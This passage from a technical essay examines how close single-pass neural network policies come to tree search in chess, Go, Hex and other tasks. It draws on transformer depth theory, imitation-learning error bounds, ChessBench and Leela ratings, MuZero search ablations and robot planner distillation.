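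B_(m+1)(i, j) is true if, for some k, B_m(i, k) and B_m(k, j) are both true.

The first round finds that A connects to C through B. The second joins A–C to C–E, and the third joins A–E to E–I. Three rounds cover eight doors, and ten would cover 1,024. To choose a move, the program can pick a neighbouring room from which the goal is reachable.

Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer could do this with two layers per round. It sets aside one slot for every pair of rooms and one for every triple. In the first layer, the slot for (i, k, j) checks the pairs (i, k) and (k, j). In the second, the slot for (i, j) checks whether any triple (i, k, j) succeeded. Including some bookkeeping, the construction takes 18 + 2·log₂ n layers for n rooms, with the logarithm rounded up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 rooms.

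The method reduces the depth needed but requires much more width. With 128 rooms, the pairs and triples take up about 2.1 million slots. In chess, there are about 27,000 positions three moves ahead, and a slot for every triple of them would require about 20 trillion slots. Leela's network has 64, one for each square, so it could not apply path doubling to every position within reach. It might apply something similar to a small graph, such as the squares a knight can reach, or to a few selected lines.

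These constructions were designed by hand, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a related task, similar to tracking a board through a series of moves. The transformers read up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects and had to give the combined result after each one. According to curves fitted to the best runs, a 6-layer network stays at least 95 percent accurate for about 23 rearrangements, and a 24-layer network for about 310. Doubling the 6-layer network's width from 512 to 1,024 raises its limit only to about 30. For connectivity itself, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that training can produce a real algorithm, but only with the right data, and cites experiments in which larger graphs made the task harder to learn.

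### What changes when there is an opponent

Path doubling works for a single agent, which can choose the midpoint k. In a two-player game, the opponent also influences which positions arise, so two half-paths that each look passable may not combine into a win.

The difference also appears in complexity theory. When it is your move, a position is winning if at least one move leads to a winning position, and when it is your opponent's move, it is winning for you only if every reply does. A graph of game positions therefore works like a circuit of OR and AND gates, and finding the winner means evaluating the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal list circuit evaluation among the problems that transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve in general, unless every problem with an efficient step-by-step solution also has a very fast parallel one, which most theorists doubt.

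Forced lines are an exception because the opponent has only one reply. In the knight-to-g6 puzzle, Black must capture with the pawn, so finding the checkmate is more like finding a path than comparing defences. A network could do well on such puzzles and still play poorly when the opponent has several adequate replies.

### Large boards and real ones

The time needed to decide who wins from a given position in chess or Go provably grows exponentially with the size of the board, though the proof for Go assumes the Japanese rule on repeated positions. Deciding who wins at Hex on boards of growing size is among the hardest problems in a class called PSPACE. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems.

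A fixed amount of computation per move does not necessarily make a policy much weaker than search, because practical search has the same limit. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move are also a fixed amount of computation, and they could not give perfect play on ever larger boards either. However, search can spend more time on a difficult position, such as a long ladder in Go (a forced chase that can cross the board), while a network's depth stays the same.

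The hardness results also concern perfect play in the worst positions, while real games require good moves in the positions that come up. An ordinary chessboard allows a finite number of positions, so some fixed network could in principle play all of them perfectly. That network might be too large to build, but the hardness results give no estimate of its size.

The theorems also constrain trained networks less than ordinary programs, because a network's weights can store the results of computation done before the game, and the theory sets no limit on how long that computation took. Theorists expect that networks of polynomial size would still fail on large enough boards, however long they trained, but this is also unproven. We therefore can't use the theorems to determine how close a policy can get to search on an 8×8 board.

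### How small errors add up over a game

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much an imitator can lose when its mistakes lead it into situations that its expert would have avoided. Suppose a policy imitates an expert over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that in situations the expert reaches, it differs from the expert with probability ε. Then

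cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation for the square. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy cannot recover, it does badly in all the remaining T − t + 1 steps.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 lost steps, and summing the probabilities directly gives about 4.9. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the sum to about 18.8, almost four times as much. With continuous actions, as in robot control, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps for some smooth policies.

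Training on the policy's own situations, as in the later rounds of the Hex imitation test, can prevent much of this. Ross and colleagues call their algorithm for this DAgger. In one of their tests, the expert was a near-optimal planner for the game *Super Mario Bros.* If ε is now the error rate in the policy's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 3, the expected loss on the 100-step task is at most 0.3 steps.

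This doesn't help if a single mistake is irreversible, because u can then be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that every algorithm has quadratic growth on some problem, even if it can query the expert during training.

Expert iteration trains on the apprentice's own positions, so the better bound applies. In chess, if only the result counts, one mistake can lose at most one game, so u is at most 1. A policy that differs from its expert on 1 percent of moves would then lose at most 0.4 games on average over 40 moves, and less if many of the differences are harmless. The bound assumes that the policy meets the same kinds of position as in training, which an opponent can prevent. ε can't fall below the error of the best policy the network can represent, so any error from limited capacity can recur on every move.

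### A short search that would fit

None of these limits rules out a small selection loop inside a network. If a loop runs a fixed number of times, a programmer can unroll it by writing out its steps once for each round, and a network can use successive layers in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer that repeats the same layers a fixed number of times is a special case of an ordinary transformer.

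Suppose a chess network proposes three moves and predicts the three most likely replies to each. It scores the nine resulting positions, finds the worst score for each move, and picks the move whose worst score is highest. This takes five operations in sequence, since the network can handle the nine positions in parallel. If each operation took two layers, the search would use ten of Leela's fifteen layers. Though very small, it would meet the definition of explicit internal search.

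Training may not produce such a loop. An ordinary network has separate weights in each layer, so it would have to relearn how the pieces move for each round of the loop. Dong and colleagues tried a network whose structure repeated the Bellman equation layer after layer. It could have represented the complicated values in their jagged toy problem, but it was hard to train even there. Fifteen layers of heuristics would satisfy all the same limits, and the theory doesn't determine whether a trained network will contain those or the loop.

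## Playing strength with and without search

The theory does not settle how close a policy can come to search on a board of ordinary size, so researchers have to measure it. The simplest way is to compare the ratings of one trained network playing with and without search.

The Elo scale turns a rating lead into an expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A player who is d points ahead has the expected score

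E(d) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, 400 gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change them.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

Silver and colleagues' *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero reports a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. They also entered the network without search, always playing its most probable move. The full program reached 5,185 Elo, and the network alone reached 3,055.

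Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. (The paper's methods section prints the formula with e in place of 10, but only base 10 gives the 75 percent chance of winning that the paper states for a 200-point gap.) A direct match could not confirm this figure because the network would almost certainly lose every game of any match short enough to play, so its rating has to rest on results against weaker programs.

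AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, ran its search on 176 graphics processors. It rated 3,144, only 89 points above the newer raw network, which chose each move in a single pass without search. That gap gives the raw network an expected score of about 37 percent against AlphaGo Fan.

Part of the 2,130-point gap comes from the length of the search. The policy learned from searches that took only about 0.4 seconds per move, while the tournament searches took five seconds, which probably allowed many more simulations.

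### Two kinds of player without search

Researchers use the word "searchless" both for raw policies, which run the network once per decision, and for one-step selection. In one-step selection, ordinary code outside the network uses it to score each legal move, then plays the move with the best score. In chess, this means running the network about 30 times per decision.

One-step selection also comes in two versions. With a state-value network, the outside program makes the move on the board and the network evaluates the new position. An action-value network receives the current position and the name of a move, so the network itself has to work out the move's effect.

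In the knight-to-g6 puzzle, a state-value network would receive the board with the knight already on g6. It would still have to recognize that Black is lost, but the first step of lookahead would be done. A raw policy would have to choose the move from the original position. Strong play by one-step selection is therefore weaker evidence of what a single pass can do than strong play by a raw policy, even though one-step selection is not usually called a tree search.

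### The ChessBench study

The largest public test of this kind distilled Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, into transformers. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish searched each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. These 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values, would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute. Ruoss and colleagues released the data as ChessBench.

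Three models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, learned to predict these values. For each position and move, a model assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bands between 0 and 100 percent. A program outside the model uses these probabilities to calculate the average value of each move and plays the move with the highest average, so all three models play by one-step selection.

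The researchers ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players and set the scale so that the 270M model had 2299 points, its rating against bots on Lichess. They also tested the players on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move of the solution was correct. They included three forms each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

| Player | Way of choosing a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
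|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench 9M | one-step selection | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench 136M | one-step selection | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench 270M | one-step selection | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | raw policy | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | one-step selection | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | raw policy | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | one-step selection | 2418 | 95.9% |
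| Leela | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s for the whole position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The 270M model finished 412 Elo points behind the Stockfish setting that labelled its data, which gives it an expected score of about 8.5 percent against that setting. The setting made Stockfish spend equal time on every legal move, including hopeless ones. When Stockfish could divide about the same total time freely among moves, its rating was 224 points higher.

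The 270M model also had help from outside the network. Its program checked for draws by repetition, and when the model rated each of its top five moves as more than 99 percent likely to win, Stockfish chose among them.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorizing positions can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position outside the training data, which included only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions. This is a convincing argument against memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model uses general heuristics or internal search. The 9M model's skill also depended on familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled places, its rating against bots was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

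### One network, three ways of playing

The AlphaZero and Leela rows isolate the effect of search better, because each program used the same network in all three forms. Going from the raw policy to 400 simulations added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. One-step selection accounted for 215 of AlphaZero's points (31 percent) and 126 of Leela's (22 percent). On the puzzles, it accounted for about two thirds of the gain for both programs.

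The 270M model and Leela's raw policy have almost the same rating, 2299 and 2292, but this is not a fair comparison of methods because the 270M model scored about 30 moves per decision, while Leela's network ran once. The 270M model also learned from Stockfish's values for positions in human games, whereas Leela's network learned from the visit counts and results of self-play. Leela's network also receives the preceding positions, which the ChessBench models do not. If Leela also uses one-step selection, it leads by 119 points, but the differences in data and input remain.

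This Leela network appears to be the one in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. In the ChessBench study, Ruoss and colleagues call it T82 and describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. Sandmann and colleagues describe the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, T82-768x15x24h, as a transformer with 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. The matching name and sizes suggest that the two are the same network and that the ChessBench study is wrong to call it convolutional. If so, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied is rated about 2292 without search and gains 566 points from a fairly short search.

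Thinking time would be a misleading measure of how much computation each method uses. In the ChessBench study, Leela took about 117 milliseconds with one-step selection and 116 with 400 simulations. One-step selection was that slow because the program evaluated the moves one after another. The raw policy took 4.3 milliseconds.

The gap between play with and without search is larger for a smaller network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.3 million parameters by AlphaZero's method for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He rated it against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so his ratings are on a different scale from those of the ChessBench tournament. The raw policy was rated 1,658. With search, the same network was rated 2,456 at 100 simulations per move, 2,925 at 1,000, and 3,251 at 100,000. Half of the total gain came from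 the first 100 simulations.

The searches that labelled Braun's training data ran 300 to 800 simulations, so the finished policy was about 800 points weaker than a search with fewer simulations than any it had learned from. The comparison slightly favours search, since the training searches used earlier, weaker versions of the network, but the policy was clearly far from the fixed point at which search would change nothing.

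### What the network predicts, and how deep it is

Ruoss and colleagues also compared training targets using 9M-parameter models. On a smaller set of 1,000 puzzles, a raw policy trained on Stockfish's best moves (behavioural cloning) solved 65.7 percent, a state-value model 77.5 percent, and an action-value model 83.3 percent. But the same games provide about 30 times as many action-values as best moves, because every legal move has its own value.

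When all three models were trained on 40 million examples each, the advantage of action-values disappeared. The state-value player was 264 Elo points stronger than the raw policy and the action-value player 252 points stronger, with margins of error a little over 20 points. A 264-point lead means an expected score of 82 percent.

Ruoss and colleagues think the raw policy was weaker mainly because a best-move label contains less information, and they suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. In the Hex experiments, a similar change of label added only about 50 points. Ruoss and colleagues' two value-trained players also used one-step selection during play, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that selection from the benefit of better labels.

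For depth, the researchers kept the number of parameters constant and varied the number of layers:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

They conclude that depth helps but that the gains level off at around 16 layers. With 1,000 puzzles, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the last three results are hard to tell apart, and the odd result for four layers suggests that some runs trained badly. Each deeper network was also narrower, which could hide a benefit from depth. The main models give a cleaner comparison because the 136M and 270M models have the same width. Going from eight layers in the 136M model to 16 in the 270M model added 40 Elo.

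Ruoss and colleagues point out that deeper networks might carry out more rounds of a search-like computation. Heuristics that build on one another would also need several layers, so the result fits both explanations.

Training the small model on labels from a longer Stockfish search didn't improve its puzzle accuracy, which was 84.0 percent when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each move and 83.3 percent when it had half a second. How much a network of this size can learn seems to limit its accuracy more than the quality of the labels does.

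### Leela's newer transformers

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of 243 million parameters on 500 million of Leela's self-play games, in which Leela chose each move by searching 600 positions. The network's raw policy surpassed the 270M model, reaching 2347 on a scale anchored to that model's rating of 2299. It needed about 13 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with about 427 billion for the 270M model.

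Much of the improvement came from how the transformer represents the board. Ordinary text transformers often give more weight to neighbouring items. In chess, a bishop in one corner can matter more to the opposite corner than to the square beside it, so Monroe and Chalmers let the network learn a separate relation for each pair of squares.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 191 million parameters that adjusts these relations to the position on the board. The network's raw policy reached 2374 ± 37 with 7.6 billion operations per move.

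The two papers and the ChessBench study together provide five networks whose raw policy can be compared with one-step selection. In each row, both players use the same network and therefore the same training data.

| Network | Raw policy | One-step selection | Gain | Puzzles solved, raw and one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 215 | 56.1%, 82.0% |
| Leela T82 (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 126 | 88.6%, 95.9% |
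| Leela convolutional network (Monroe and colleagues) | 2096 | 2168 | 72 | 82.1%, 92.5% |
| Leela transformer, 243M (Monroe and Chalmers) | 2347 | 2385 | 38 | 93.5%, 97.6% |
| Leela transformer, 191M (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | 92 | 93.5%, 97.2% |

The gains are more reliable than the ratings. For example, Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's raw policy at 1620, a figure apparently taken from an earlier version of the ChessBench study. The current version lists it at 1777.

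One-step selection helped every network, cutting its share of unsolved puzzles by more than half. If a policy already compared all the moves internally, as accurately as the network can evaluate the resulting positions, making the same comparison in outside code should add little. The gains therefore suggest that one pass doesn't fully reproduce even a one-step search with the same network. This evidence isn't decisive, because the policy was trained to predict visit counts rather than pick the highest-value move. The outside program also runs a full pass for each candidate, which is far more computation per move than a single pass allows.

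Better networks still benefit from search. Monroe and colleagues found that the full Leela engine was more than 100 points stronger with their transformer than with the convolutional network. The gap between the two networks' raw policies, which play without search, was 278 points. Search may narrow the gap by making up for some of the weaker network's errors, although strong engines also draw more often, which compresses their ratings. The full engine and the raw policies played in separate matches, so these results don't show how much stronger the engine was than its own raw policy.

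The newest attempt to strengthen a raw policy dropped search from training. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that imitating a search is the wrong preparation for playing without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards, and a policy that plays alone reaches different positions from those in the search's games. They started from Leela's released transformer, which has a published rating of 2374, and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. A penalty kept its move probabilities close to the original model's.

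The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points, reaching about 2391. It scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that it was the best of many versions, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain. If the mismatch they describe were the main reason raw policies trail search, correcting it should have helped more. But the extra training lasted only 2,000 updates, and a longer run with a looser penalty might gain more.

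### Ratings against humans and against bots

The 270M ChessBench model became known for its rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, a grandmaster's level on that site. Its rating against bots was 2299. A rating of 2895 would place the model above Leela with search in the tournament table, but the table's ratings come from a different group of players.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, which gives the model more chances to spoil a win. Humans and bots also rarely play each other on Lichess, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. The model also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than humans do. No experiment separates these explanations. The second concerns only how playing strength is measured, but the other two point to weaknesses that search could correct.

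Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They note that online ratings are much higher than ratings from in-person games, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits used in serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* does report a result that does not rely on online ratings.

In that 2026 paper, Leela's policy network won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Five games are weak evidence of its strength, since a player who wins 55 percent of such games would win all five about one time in twenty.

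### How much of the benefit a policy captures

Whether a policy captures "most of the benefit" of search depends on how we measure the benefit. In expected score, the answer is no for every pair here:

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw policy | AlphaGo Zero, 5 s search | 2,130 | 0.0005% |
| Braun's network, raw policy | same network, 100 simulations | 798 | 1.0% |
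| AlphaZero in chess, raw policy | same network, 400 simulations | 693 | 1.8% |
| Leela T82, raw policy | same network, 400 simulations | 566 | 3.7% |
| Leela T82, one-step selection | same network, 400 simulations | 440 | 7.4% |
| ChessBench 270M, one-step selection | its Stockfish teacher | 412 | 8.5% |

Someone might instead ask what share of the rating the policy retains:

share = (raw rating − baseline) / (rating with search − baseline).

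For Leela T82, the share is 80 percent with a baseline of zero, 70 percent with a baseline of 1,000, and 48 percent with AlphaZero's raw policy as the baseline. None of these is the correct share, because the Elo scale has no natural zero.

The measured gap also depends on the opponents. Against bots on Lichess, Leela's raw policy was rated 2224 and its 400-simulation search 2620. That 396-point gap implies an expected score of 9 percent for the policy against the search, instead of 3.7 percent, though each rating is based on fewer than 50 games.

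Puzzle accuracy does have a natural zero, and policies look much better by this measure. Leela's raw policy solved 88.6 percent of the puzzles and its search solved 99.6 percent, so the policy solved 89 percent as many puzzles as the search. The policy looks much worse when failures are compared, because it failed on 11.4 percent of the puzzles, about 28 times the search's 0.4 percent.

Failures matter more in a full game, where small error rates compound. Over 40 moves, a player with 99.0 percent move accuracy plays without a blunder in 67 percent of games, compared with 96 percent for a player with 99.9 percent accuracy.

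Puzzles also test only part of what a player needs. The 270M model and AlphaZero with search solved almost the same share of puzzles, 95.4 and 95.6 percent, but the 270M model was 171 Elo points weaker. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Leela's network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but it lost 258 Elo points and scored only 22 percent in 1,000 games against the original.

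A policy's strength can also be measured by the searches it can match. AlphaGo Zero's raw network came close to AlphaGo Fan, and the Hex apprentice matched a 10,000-simulation search that evaluated positions by random play. Both searches used poorer knowledge of the game than the policies did. When the search uses the policy's own network, as in Braun's test, 100 simulations are enough to beat the policy in almost every game.

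## Experiments that vary search in training and in use

Comparing a network's rating with and without search shows how much search adds during play, but not how much of the policy's own strength came from search in training, because programs like AlphaZero search during both training and play. Controlled experiments can separate the two effects by varying search in one phase and holding it fixed in the other.

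### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search during play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using networks that ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo and rated every snapshot relative to that. His best models matched MoHex.

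In training, every model chose its moves with a search of 64 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from 512 nodes down to one. With a single node, the tree contains only the current position, so little more than the network's own policy is left. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute removed the need for about a fifteenfold amount of compute during play, until the search was down to a single node. Since the base-10 logarithm of 15 is about 1.18, this means that

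compute needed per move ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18).

Suppose a model needs 512 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. If the network stays the same size, ten times as much training would reduce this to 512/15, or about 34 nodes. A hundred times as much would reduce it to about two, and about 200 times as much would reduce it to one.

Whether extra training saves compute overall depends on how much the program plays. Suppose training uses 1 million units of compute and each move uses 15, but with ten times the training each move uses only 1. The extra 9 million units save 14 units per move, so training more uses less compute overall after about 640,000 moves, or 16,000 games in which the program makes 40 moves.

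The result surprised Jones, who had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute. His explanation is that a search during play only has to optimize for one position, while training must optimize over the whole distribution of positions. This would explain why training takes so much more compute than a single search, but it doesn't predict the ratio of 15 to 10.

Much of the compute in AlphaZero's training also goes into search. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and their networks made about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass that updated the weights. Nearly all of the forward passes were for search in self-play. Jones's trade-off is therefore largely between search during training and search during play. Jones kept the training search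 at 64 nodes and spent the extra compute on larger networks and longer runs, so his experiment doesn't show whether longer searches in training would have been a better use of that compute.

The amount of search that extra training can replace may also differ between games. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 220 Elo points in Connect Four and Pentago, compared with about 500 in Hex. Neumann and Gros call the reason unclear and suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks might be responsible. If search during play helps at least as much in those two games as in Hex, ten times the training would replace less than the fifteen times the search that it replaces in Hex.

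Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some level of compute, which might indicate that a model had learned a key insight, but he found no jumps. This is only weak evidence against internal search, because a network that suddenly learned to search internally might well have produced a jump, but one whose internal search improved gradually would not have.

Jones also describes a toy model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two thirds of the numbers and so wins two thirds of the games, which is close to what he measured in Hex. This would fit players that choose strategies from pools that grow with compute, but he accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

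### Removing search from MuZero one use at a time

A program like MuZero uses search to produce training labels, to choose actions during training (which determines what situations the data contain), and to choose actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that each used search for only some of these purposes. They tested these versions on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks.

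The simplest version looked one step ahead to produce its labels and otherwise acted from the policy. It still used the learned model to compare actions, so it was not completely free of search. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, its median score across the tasks was 46.7. The table gives the scores of three versions that used deeper search in training but none afterwards:

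| Task | Deeper search for both labels and data | Deeper search for labels only | Deeper search for data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
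| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

Deeper search in training raised the median by about 44 points, and adding search after training raised it by only another 10. Most of the benefit of search in these tasks therefore came from giving the policy better labels and better data to train on.

Acrobot and Go were large exceptions to the median. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum, it lost about two thirds of its score without search at evaluation. In Go, removing a search of 150 simulations reduced the agent's win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, from 72 to 40 percent. That is a loss of about 235 points under the Elo formula.

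In Sokoban, the share of levels solved fell from 97 to 85 percent, so the share left unsolved rose fivefold, from 3 to 15 percent. The agents without search also sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable action, and some of their losses may come from that randomness.

Whether labels or data mattered more depended on the task. In Sokoban, using deeper search only to generate data was useless, while using it only to produce labels gave a score of 69.4. In Acrobot, using deeper search only for labels achieved nothing. That version did earn reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict what the agent would observe, so a poor model was probably part of the problem.

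Search can help train a policy even if the policy never imitates the search's choices. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use tree search to explore games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. They keep the states on successful paths and discard the actions. They then train an agent, starting it near the end of a successful path and moving the starting point back as the agent improves. The resulting policies play without search, and Mhammedi and Cohan report that these policies score much higher than earlier methods that used no game-specific knowledge.

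### How much search the training needs

The searches in training did not have to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps and compared the resulting policies with those trained using trees of unlimited depth. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in both. This fits the earlier account of expert iteration, in which each search builds on the ones before it.

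More simulations per move generally produced a stronger policy, but very large numbers made it worse in many tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

Hamrick and colleagues warn that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, perhaps including some that seem to, such as Sokoban. The 10-point median gain from search at evaluation therefore depends on the tasks they tested, and would probably have been larger if more of those tasks had been games like Go.

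### How a poor model can hide the value of search

If search adds little to a trained policy, the policy may already have learned what search would contribute, or the search may be bad. MuZero, for example, searches with a learned model, and errors in that model can prevent the search from finding better actions.

An invented example shows how. Suppose an agent can choose between three plans, and its policy favours the familiar one:

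| Plan | True value | Value predicted by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 8 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar plan A | 10 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar plan B | 2 | 9 |

A search with the true model would choose plan A and gain 2 points over the policy. An unconstrained search with the learned model would choose plan B and lose 6 points. If the policy keeps the search close to the familiar plan, the search gains nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that no search could improve on the policy.

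In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and policies instead of the next screen or state. Its predictions were accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew with the number of steps. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take, which a search would need to evaluate correctly to discover a new plan.

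The researchers then ran MCTS with either the learned model or the true one. With each model, they either guided the search with MuZero's policy or gave every action the same prior probability, a setup they call free search. To isolate the effect of the model, they replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model.

Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search, search with the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were small compared with those from the true model. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy alone.

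He et al. conclude that the policy in MuZero's search points out promising actions and also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that searches guided by the policy followed paths with smaller prediction errors than searches without that guidance.

The ordinary MuZero search, with its value network, played substantially better than the policy in all three tasks. In Breakout, where the model alone gave no gain, the value network probably accounted for much of this advantage. The three tasks are simple compared with chess or Go, so the results don't show how well MuZero's model would support free search in those games.

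When Hamrick and colleagues gave their trained agents a perfect simulator to search with, the median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about 2 percentage points, so the learned model was not the main limit on search for most of these tasks. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

The value network can also make search fail. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than using the policy.

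In chess, this kind of one-step selection improved all five networks in the earlier comparison. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that their value network was unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, because its training data contained little of what followed them. One-step selection therefore works only if the value estimates are accurate for bad moves as well as good ones.

The same weakness limited how much search helped in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but they still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the unfamiliar kind of maze. Search can also inherit mistakes from a policy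 and value network trained on the old mazes.

### Distilling planners into robot policies

Engineers have a practical reason to replace search with a policy in robots, because the hand or arm has to keep moving while the program computes the next action. *PlayPolicy*, by He, Dou and colleagues (2026), reports success rates and decision times for a planner and the policy they distilled from it. The task is to turn a cube in a robot hand to a requested orientation.

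The planner chooses hand movements using a loop written in ordinary code. A network trained on human play proposes 1,024 short sequences of movements, and a learned model predicts how each would move the cube. The program scores the predicted results against the goal, carries out the start of the best sequence, then plans again.

To distil the planner, the researchers paired each of 54,000 recorded situations with 24 goals. Using only the learned model, the planner chose a movement for every pair, producing 1.3 million labels. A second network learned to predict these choices from the situation and the goal.

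The table gives success rates in simulation at three tolerances. The third controller learned from recorded play, without labels from a planner, by treating the orientation each recording reached as that recording's goal.

| Controller | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% | 133.6 ms |
| Policy distilled from the planner | 40.6% | 72.7% | 86.7% | 21.8 ms |
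| Policy trained on recorded play | 25.8% | 53.9% | 71.9% | not given |

The distilled policy was about six times as fast as the planner, based on the paper's timings, although the paper reports seven. Its success rate was 90 percent of the planner's at the loosest tolerance and 56 percent at the tightest. It also beat the policy trained on recorded play by 15 to 19 points, so the planner's labels provided something useful that the recordings alone did not.

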